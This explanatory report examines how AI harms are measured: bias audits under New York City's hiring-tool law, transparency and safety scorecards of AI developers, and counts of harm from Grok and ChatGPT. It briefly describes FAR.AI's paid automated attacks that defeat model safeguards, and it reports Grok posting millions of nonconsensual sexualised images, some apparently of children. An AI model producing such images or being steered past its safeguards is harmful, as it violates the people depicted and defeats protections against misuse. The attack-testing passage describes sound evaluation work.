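The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. In an example from its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool selects 215 of 412 white men (52.2%), the group with the highest selection rate, and 95 of 226 Black men (42.0%). The impact ratio for Black men is 42.0 / 52.2, or about 0.81. Auditors must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combined ratios can reveal gaps like those *Gender Shades* found for darker-skinned women.

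American regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and calls for a closer look. Small groups can fall below 0.8 by chance. In DCWP's example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, and selecting one more would raise it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some meaningless ratios, but it often leaves Indigenous applicants without a result.

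When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, object that employers set their own cut-offs, which may be far from the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 of the men and 48 of the women score above the median. The ratio for women is 48/52, or 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 14 of them are men, the ratio is 6/14, or 0.43, but the audit doesn't have to report it.

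### One ratio for many employers

Employers that use the same tool can share an audit based on their combined data, as long as each one that has already used the tool contributes its own records. Combining the data can hide a low ratio at one employer, as in this invented example.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.60 |
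| Other employers | 450 of 900 (50%) | 441 of 900 (49%) | 0.98 |
| All combined | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 471 of 1,000 (47.1%) | 0.94 |

Employer A can post 0.94, and an applicant has no way to find the 0.60. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data in an audit came from the employer that posted it. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to contain some of the same results.

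Pooling can also make employers look worse than they are. If women mostly apply to employers that reject nearly everyone, the combined ratio for women will be low even if each employer selects men and women at the same rate.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices from 391 employers. Most employers came from lists of companies that had hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships. The students searched as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the findings and emailed the employers, which produced two more audits.

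The researchers found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, they found audits from 14 and notices from 12. The sample included some employers that the researchers already knew had posted audits, so 5% may overstate the share of similar employers that had done so.

Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing from the other 95%, and only some of those reasons would be breaches of the law.

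| Possible reason | Would it be a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer doesn't use such a tool | No |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but chose not to post it | Yes, if it is using the tool |
| It sent the notice by email or post | No, but this explains only a missing notice |
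| It posted the documents where the students didn't find them | Possibly, since the audit must be conspicuous |

The researchers call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can count only the employers that comply, because nobody knows how many others use a tool that the law covers. Of the 26 employers that completed the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

A longer search had similar results. By November 2024, after hundreds of hours of work, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Yet according to an industry report, over 98% of Fortune 500 companies used applicant tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

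### Employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. Under DCWP's rule, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

If an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight in choosing whom to interview, and gives two other criteria 30% each, the law covers the tool. If the employer weights all three equally, the law no longer covers it, even though the software and any bias in it are the same.

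A factory can also avoid reporting its toxic releases by staying just under a threshold, but an inspector can check the amount of solvent. It is much harder for an outsider to establish how heavily recruiters rely on a score, and the employer makes the first judgment itself. According to Gerchick and colleagues, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) found that industry lobbying had helped shape the definition.

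### Why a lawyer might advise against posting

An employer that posts a ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination, including the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. No federal rule protects employers from liability over results they publish to comply with Local Law 144. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may therefore consider it safer to break the city's law than to obey it.

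A violation that lasts all year would cost an employer at most $547,500 in fines. If the employer thinks it has a 2% chance of paying that, the expected cost of not posting the ratio is about $11,000. If posting it adds a 5% chance of losing a $1 million lawsuit, the expected cost of posting is $50,000. These probabilities are invented, but the city's weak enforcement makes a low chance of a fine realistic. In the earlier model of a company's choices, more publicity raised L, the cost of a bad number. Here, employers that comply bear most of that cost, so raising it gives the others more reason not to post.

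There is some direct evidence that employers hide results. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that some clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it. The auditors said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, yet only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. One employer had taken down an audit with low ratios in two demographic areas. It did not reply to the researchers, and it may have removed the audit because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

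However, Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits in their larger collection had at least one ratio below 0.8, so many employers and vendors did post unflattering numbers. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because each audit contains many ratios. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance (nine in 386) of being below 0.8, an audit with 20 independent ratios would have a 37% chance of including at least one low ratio. Selective posting still looks likely, but neither study can show how common it is.

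### Missing applicants and random scores

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and auditors leave them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues found missing race or sex data in 83% of audits, and in several the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 45 of the 100 women who stated their sex, for a ratio of 0.90, and another 20 applicants didn't state theirs. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them all, the true selection rate for women would be 45/120, or 37.5%, and the ratio would be 0.75.

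When the researchers applied this worst case to the real audits, they found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The worst case is unrealistic, because the missing applicants can't all belong to every group at once. If the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, 28% of the ratios could still have been below 0.8.

Employers without enough records of their own may use test data instead, and 16% of the reports did. One audit used applicant scores from a random number generator. Random scores don't favour any group, so an audit like this would tend to find little bias, however biased the real tool was.

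Even a sound audit is hard for an applicant to use. Cornell's students often gave up after clicking through nearly 20 pages, and the city didn't require the reports to explain that a lower ratio means a larger gap. Applicants also have no comparable figure for human recruiters, who may be more biased than the software. The city doesn't require employers to offer another selection process to applicants who object to the tool. In terms of the action cycle, most applicants never see the ratio, and those who do can't do much with it except apply elsewhere.

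### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP had checked 32 companies that had posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the posting. The comparison shows how carefully DCWP read the audits, but it doesn't show how many employers had ignored the law, because it covers only companies that had posted something. DCWP had not used its own formal procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

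DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but the complaint system barely worked. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to report problems with hiring tools, the hotline misdirected 75% of the calls, and they never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer. Very few people complained, which is unsurprising because a rejected applicant usually can't tell whether software was involved, let alone how much weight it had.

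It is unclear whether DCWP could have acted without a complaint. Wright and colleagues say the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller concluded that DCWP could enforce the law proactively but rarely did.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking and training, and more technical help with reviewing audits. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt expect stronger enforcement anyway, though they write for DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits and so gains if employers worry about fines.

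### New leadership in 2026

Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner in early 2026. The department also has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's priorities and advises companies to identify any automated hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine has emphasised enforcing existing laws on AI. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

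These changes could make a fine more likely, but they don't fix the definition that lets employers exclude themselves. In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144, and it is not clear that the city has fined anyone since.

### Has any software changed?

Neither Wright and colleagues nor Gerchick and colleagues report any employer or vendor changing a tool because of a posted ratio, though such changes may have happened without outsiders noticing. Of the 25 reports that Gerchick and colleagues found from 2023, only 13 had a successor in 2024. The 2024 reports had no information on whether the vendor had changed the software, and some used data from the same period as their 2023 versions. A rise in the ratio could therefore come from better software, different applicants or a different choice of data. The second audit of facial analysis software avoided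 most of this uncertainty by testing new versions on the same faces as the first.

The best argument that the law has done some good is that it made companies start measuring. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 organisations that had carried out audits, covering tools from 22 vendors. Five vendors had published audits within a month of the law taking effect, even though it binds only employers and employment agencies. Their customers presumably needed the results, which gives a city a way to influence software companies outside its jurisdiction. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that the audit company Eticas built to automate the calculations.

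Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Wright and colleagues are a little more hopeful, and think the law is most likely to help by making employers consider what their tools do and whether they need them. One employer told the researchers it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. Its New York applicants are better off only if the recruiters who replaced the software are less biased, and the law doesn't require anyone to measure that.

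## Scorecards and safety rankings of AI developers

New York City left employers to arrange audits of their own hiring software, but several outside groups rate AI developers whether or not the developers agree. Some groups score what a company discloses or promises, and others test what its models do. Neither kind of rating measures how many people are harmed, so a better score is at most indirect evidence of less harm.

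### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. A foundation model is a large AI model that can serve many purposes, such as those behind ChatGPT. The researchers score each developer's main model on 100 indicators, giving one point for each that the developer's disclosures satisfy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has 34 indicators on what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 on the model itself and 36 on how people use it. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time.

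Companies earn points for disclosure, so a developer that publishes alarming results from its risk tests earns the same point as one that publishes reassuring results. The total can also hide what matters most for safety. In the first edition, Hugging Face came second with 53 points but scored 0% on risk, according to Fortune (2023).

| Edition | Companies | Who compiled the information | Indicators | Average score | Top score |
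|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | The researchers | Original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | The companies | Original 100 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six | Revised 100 | 41 | 95 |

The 2024 rise came largely from the new way of collecting information. Each company filled in a report for the researchers and could use it to publish new facts, which companies did on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some of these facts were minor, such as not having used human labour to create training data, but several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used.

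This is the best-documented response to any of the AI scorecards. The companies published the facts in reports they wrote for the index, so the index almost certainly caused the disclosures. Wan and colleagues also credit the index with leading some developers to say how they protect their models from theft, which eight of the 13 did in 2025. In both cases the companies changed what they published, which doesn't show that anyone made a model safer or harder to steal.

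### How much of the 2025 fall was real?

The average fell by 17 points in 2025, but three things had changed at once. Only nine of the 100 indicators were unchanged, and the researchers made several others stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by clearly describing several things its model could do, but now it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. Fewer companies wrote their own reports. The researchers also added four developers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), which averaged about 22 points.

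Nine companies had scores in both years. The average for eight of them fell from about 53 to about 47, and the ninth, AI21 Labs, also slipped. The fall for companies already in the index was therefore about a third of the headline figure, and stricter indicators could explain some of it. But IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta lost 29 and Mistral lost 37.

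Specific facts that companies stopped publishing are better evidence of a retreat. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data and how much energy it used. Meta still disclosed the type of chip it used but not the number, and it released no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Google published its documentation for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments, according to Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). Several large developers clearly became more secretive, but the drop from 58 to 41 is a poor measure of how much.

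### Who gains from a good score

The four developers that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points in 2025, compared with about 30 for those that sell to both businesses and consumers and about 23 for the two that focus on consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the risk when they build a product on someone else's model. For example, a bank might want to know whether the training data included pirated books, which someone using a chatbot to plan a holiday probably won't ask about.

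The explanation is plausible, but all four business-focused developers also wrote their own reports, and self-written reports scored about twice as high as those the researchers compiled. Self-reporting can't account for the whole gap, because Google, Meta and OpenAI also wrote their own reports and averaged only 36. Selection may account for more of it, since the four business-focused developers that took part may be unusually open. Ten companies that the researchers approached did not take part, and one of them said this sort of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses.

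Five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored between 31 and 46. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but the researchers know of no evidence that it coordinates what the five disclose. The researchers think each company wants to avoid a very low score and has little to gain from a high one.

Disclosing more can also hurt a developer. Google told the researchers that figures on computing power could help competitors and attackers. Copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their training data, just as the threat of discrimination claims discourages employers from posting bias audits. A bad score seems to do a company almost no harm once it is off the bottom of the table, so the company stops improving its score. Carmakers have more reason to aim for a high score because they can advertise a five-star rating.

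*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) asks whom AI disclosures are for and what decisions they could inform. For many of the 100 indicators, it is hard to name a reader who would act on the answer.

### Grades for safety practices

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than disclosure. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. The index's July 2026 edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave letter grades for the areas they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute then averaged the grades.

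| Company | Previous edition (winter 2025) | July 2026 | Score in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Small changes in the scores mean little. OpenAI missed a C+, which starts at 2.3, by 0.02, and the institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, since the previous edition. xAI's score fell further, from at least 1.0 to 0.65. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, which covers preparation for AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

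Most of the evidence is what companies publish about themselves, which the institute acknowledges it can't verify. The "current harms" area is the main exception, because it includes test results for the models and reports of real incidents.

After its earlier D, Meta improved, publishing a more detailed safety framework, a document setting out what level of danger in a model would trigger which precautions. The grade is a less likely cause than either new leadership or legal deadlines. The reviewers linked Meta's change of attitude to a change in its leadership, and the institute notes that developers were updating their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached.

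### The withdrawn pledges to pause

Some developers had promised in their frameworks to stop if a model came close to a specified level of danger, regardless of what competitors did. By the July edition, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such promises. Anthropic replaced its commitment with a promise to consider pausing, depending partly on its competitors. OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to other developers' actions.

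One argument for making a pause conditional is that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But if every company waits for the others, nobody stops. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The weakened pledges barely affected the companies' grades. Anthropic kept its C+ and still had the best grade for safety frameworks, a B−. Google DeepMind kept its C, and Meta's grade rose. The panel considered the weakened pledges the most troubling development of all, but the overall grade averages 37 indicators, so progress on one can offset a retreat on another.

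Four of the companies that the index graded weakened the commitments its reviewers cared about most, even though the index was by then in its fourth edition. This is also the strongest evidence that the index has limited influence. Without it, the companies might have weakened those commitments sooner or further, but competition evidently mattered more to them than a grade.

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for AI development to slow down, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Earlier in the year both companies had endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

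### A campaigner as examiner

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. Another is how the company has engaged with proposed AI safety laws. A company's grade therefore depends partly on whether it agrees with the institute about policy. That doesn't affect the finding about pause pledges, which anyone can check by comparing old and new versions of the frameworks.

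Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and that businesses using them can add whatever safety controls they need. The complaint has some basis, since one indicator covers whether a developer prevents customers from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, and such retraining is very hard to prevent once the model is on someone else's computer. But this can't explain why Mistral came last, because DeepSeek and Alibaba also release open-weight models and scored higher. Mistral also had not published a safety framework, which it could have done however it distributed its models.

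The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey it sends to companies is "already having an impact in internal discussions". His evidence was that more than half the companies had answered it, compared with very little interest at first. This is weak evidence because it comes from the head of the organisation that publishes the grades and doesn't identify anything a company changed. Answering the survey is also one of the 37 indicators, so a company can improve its result just by replying. Even so, xAI failed to reply for the first time since the first edition.

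News agencies carried the July results, in stories such as AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), so lack of publicity is probably not the problem. But it is hard for customers to act on a table in which the best grade is a C+.

### Testing the safeguards

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, started ranking models' safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with, for example, a biological or cyber attack. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the group tried the same automated attacks on four leading models. For each model, it estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a method that defeats the safeguards on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a given field.

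It found no such method for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. For xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, finding one cost less than $300.

These figures are much closer to a harm metric than a transparency score is. An outside group took the measurements under identical conditions, and a developer can't improve its result by writing a better policy. But the costs are for an attacker with little skill who has FAR.AI's own tools. An expert could probably carry out the attack for less, and the ranking doesn't measure how often people attempt such attacks.

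Of the four companies compared here, both sorts of rating put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, Google DeepMind third and xAI last, but they differ on the size of the gaps. The Future of Life Institute placed Google DeepMind only 0.27 points behind OpenAI and gave both a C+ for risk assessment, while FAR.AI found that Google's safeguards were at least 45 times cheaper to defeat than OpenAI's. Someone choosing a model by its developer's grade would not have known that the gap in safeguards was so large.

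Attackers can choose their model too, so the public's safety depends mostly on the weakest one available. If two models cost $14,000 to defeat and two cost $300, an attacker needs only $300. Doubling the cost of defeating the two strongest wouldn't change that, but raising the two weakest to $14,000 would make a large difference. Better crash protection, by contrast, helps a car's occupants whatever other people drive. A ranking of safeguards is therefore most useful if it puts pressure on the companies at the bottom.

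That pressure has a reasonable chance of leading to real fixes. According to FAR.AI, every weakness it found has a known defence that other developers already use, so a real fix should be manageable. The group also kept some of its attacks secret and could use them in a later round to catch a developer that had blocked only the published ones, which makes a cosmetic fix riskier. But the ranking is only months old, and one round isn't enough to tell whether Google or xAI improved anything because of it. That would take a second round and some sign that the ranking had prompted the work.

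MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and academics, has run a broader test called AILuminate since 2024. The test sends a model a large set of prompts about hazards such as violent crime and self-harm, and grades the model from "poor" to "excellent" according to how many of its answers are unsafe. MLCommons keeps many of the prompts secret so that developers can't train on them. Most of the grades are relative to reference models, so "good" means roughly as safe as those models, not safe by a fixed standard. The consortium's members include companies whose models it grades, so it is less independent than FAR.AI. There is no well-known case of a developer changing a model because of its AILuminate grade, but developers can also use such tests privately before release, and outsiders would not see the results.

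The newest ranking covers AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how safely leading models behave as agents, with open-weight models doing worst.

### Public relations, or a first draft of the law

Scores based on documents may mostly reward companies that are good at writing documents. After the transparency researchers sent out draft scores in 2025, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures, and their scores rose by 9.7 points on average. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. The researchers were assessing the same models, so the gains came entirely from paperwork and discussion. Some of the changes surely corrected mistakes, but companies with staff to spare have an advantage. One of the Future of Life Institute's own reviewers raised a related worry about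 "safety-washing", in which developers market their products as safer than the alternatives when they differ only marginally on the largest risks.

Defenders of the scorecards can reply that legislators are a more important audience than customers. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that when the index began, Rishi Bommasani, one of its leaders, hoped it would guide policymakers as well as motivate companies. Wan and colleagues say that the EU's AI Act incorporated the 2023 index into its transparency requirements for general-purpose models, and that the Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress, did too. If so, the index may have affected companies that never cared about their score, much as the toxic release figures mattered most once state regulators used them to set targets.

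The claim is plausible, because legislators who want to require transparency need a list of things to ask for, and the index provided one. But the claim comes from the researchers themselves, and a bill that has been introduced may not pass. Bommasani also helped write the code of practice that accompanies the EU law, so some of the influence may have come from expert advice rather than the published scores. None of this supports ranking companies, since a list of indicators without scores could have been just as useful to legislators.

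The law now influences the index in turn. For 2025, the researchers matched their training data indicators to the summary that the EU requires developers to publish, and they expect this requirement to raise scores from 2026. Such a rise would be poor evidence that the index itself changes what companies do.

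## Counts of harm from chatbots and image generators

Scorecards for AI developers rate what companies publish or how their models do in tests. Counts of what happens when people use the products are rarer, but OpenAI published one in October 2025, an estimate of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of a mental health crisis. In January 2026 outsiders counted the sexualised images that Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was posting on the social network X.

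### Counting images on X

Grok has a public account on X, which xAI owns, and users could ask it in a reply to alter someone else's photograph. In late December 2025, many people began asking it to show women, and sometimes children, in little or no clothing. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reported that the account posted 4.4 million images from December 31 to January 8, compared with about 312,000 in the previous nine days. Because the images were public, outsiders could count them without xAI's help.

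AI Forensics, a European non-profit, published the first large count, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), on January 5. Bouchaud collected 20,000 of the account's images from December 25 to January 1, without filtering for content, and used a Google AI model to classify them. Of these, 53% showed someone in minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini, and 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and got similar proportions for clothing, though a check that small could easily miss an error of several percentage points.

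Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that Copyleaks, which detects AI-generated content, found about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute among those it observed on December 31. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, monitored Grok's account for 24 hours in early January and counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). On January 22, the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, each published an estimate of the total.

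| Who counted | What they examined | Sexualised images | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyleaks | Images it observed on December 31 | One a minute | 1,440 |
| Oh | 24 hours of posts | 6,700 an hour | 161,000 |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images | 1.8 million in nine days, women only | 200,000 |
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 | 3.0 million in 11 days | 273,000 |

Copyleaks called its estimate conservative, and it covers only the images the company saw on the day the surge began. The other three estimates are reasonably close to each other, given that they cover different days and use different definitions.

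The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample, or 65%, and applied that share to all 4.6 million images Grok had posted. For a random sample that large, the sampling error is only about 0.7 percentage points either way, or some 30,000 images. The estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because CCDH scaled it up from only 101 in the sample, each representing about 230 on X. Chance alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

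Classification errors could matter more than chance. CCDH's AI classifier had an F1 score of 95%, according to the security news site Red Hot Cyber. This score combines precision (the share of flagged images that really are sexualised) with recall (the share of sexualised images that the classifier flags). If both were 95%, false alarms and misses would cancel out and the total would be correct. If precision were 91% and recall 99%, the F1 score would be the same, but the total would be about 9%, or roughly 250,000 images, too high. People checked all the images of children by hand, so this problem affects the smaller estimate for children less.

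The 3 million figure also depends on CCDH's definition, which included men and children and counted swimwear as revealing clothing. CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had agreed to the edits, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. The figure is a count of images, not victims, since some people appeared in many images and some may have asked for the picture themselves.

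### Which counts came in time

Most of the dates below come from AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026).

| January 2026 | Counts | Regulators and X |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | | French authorities open an investigation |
| 5 | AI Forensics publishes its count | |
| 7 | Bloomberg reports Oh's count | |
| 8 to 9 | | The European Commission orders X to keep its Grok records; X limits image generation to paying users |
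| 12 | | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opens an investigation; Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok |
| 14 to 15 | | California's attorney general opens an investigation; X says it has stopped Grok's account from putting real people in revealing clothing |
| 22 | The New York Times and CCDH publish their totals | |

The two largest and best-known counts can't have caused either of X's restrictions, because they came out a week after the second. The counts of January 5 and 7 were early enough to contribute, but by then France had already opened its investigation, women were complaining publicly about pictures of themselves, and anyone on X could see the images. The early counts showed that the problem was widespread, which may have helped persuade Ofcom and California to act, but nobody can separate their influence from that of the outcry.

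The restrictions reduced the harm on X. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10% by January 13 and 14. This is an independent measurement of Grok's output, so it is much better evidence than a company's promise. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* concludes that even basic safeguards can be effective, which suggests that a real fix was easy.

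The fix was incomplete, though. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account then ignored most requests for bikini pictures but still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample, made before the fix, were still accessible on January 15.

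Grok's separate app and website provide a rough comparison with X. The same company ran them, but their images were private by default, so outsiders could not count them in the same way. On January 20, people could still use Grok to make sexualised images of real individuals, and AI Forensics had found far more explicit material on the website than on X. Carmakers left a similar gap when they reinforced only the side of the car that IIHS tested. However, the EU's Digital Services Act covers X but did not cover the app or website, so legal pressure could explain the difference just as well as the counts. Months later, WIRED still found sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok. xAI removed them, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

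Outsiders can count these harms only while they can get the data. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research into sexualized images by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. X had also sued CCDH in 2023 over how it collected data for an earlier study of hate speech on the platform. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was still pending in January 2026. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit can be expensive for a small non-profit.

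### ChatGPT users in distress

Only OpenAI can count private conversations with ChatGPT, so all the figures come from the company, much as factories report their own toxic releases. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the share of weekly ChatGPT users whose conversations showed each of three kinds of warning sign. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

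| Warning sign | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Claimed fall in undesired responses, real use | Fall in undesired responses, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 65% | 39% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 65% | 52% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | About 80% | 42% |

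The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. Their sizes also don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, because many users would have been in distress anyway and some may have got useful help from it. A harm metric would need to include at least how often ChatGPT responded badly to these people.

OpenAI published the percentage by which bad responses had fallen in real use, but not how common they had been. If ChatGPT had responded badly to 10% of the 1.2 million people a week who showed signs of suicidal planning, a 65% reduction would take the number from 120,000 to 42,000. If it had responded badly to 1%, the number would fall from 12,000 to 4,200. "Badly" here means falling short of OpenAI's guidelines in any way, so some of these responses may have been harmless.

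The improvement is probably real, but its size depends on the test. In the last column, clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations. The column before it compares the new model with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. In automated tests of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of responses that met OpenAI's guidelines rose from 77% to 91%, so failures fell by about 61%. In the tests for psychosis and similar conditions, the share rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell by 89%. OpenAI wrote the guidelines, trained the model to follow them and designed the tests, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

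Outside research gives the general claim some support. International Business Times' *Chatbots Are Getting Better at Spotting Suicide Risk* (2026) reports that a study of more than 50,000 simulated conversations found that chatbots were getting better at spotting suicide risk but still had significant gaps.

### Why rare cases are hard to count

OpenAI detects these conversations with an automated system, which misses some people in crisis and flags some who are not. When very few people are in crisis, even a tiny rate of false alarms can produce far more false cases than true ones.

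Suppose 1,000 out of a million users, or 0.1%, are in crisis. A detector catches 900 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, which is 999 people. It flags 1,899 people, or 0.19% of users, which is nearly twice the true share. More than half of those flags are false alarms. If engineers then halve the false alarm rate, the detector flags about 1,400 people, and the published number falls by 26% even though just as many users are in crisis.

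A company can correct for this if it knows how accurate its detector is:

True share = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)

Here r is the share of real cases that the detector catches, and f is the share of other users whom it wrongly flags. In the example, (0.0019 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) gives the correct 0.1%. But if the company thought f was 0.05% when it was really 0.1%, its estimate would be about 0.16%, which is more than 50% too high.

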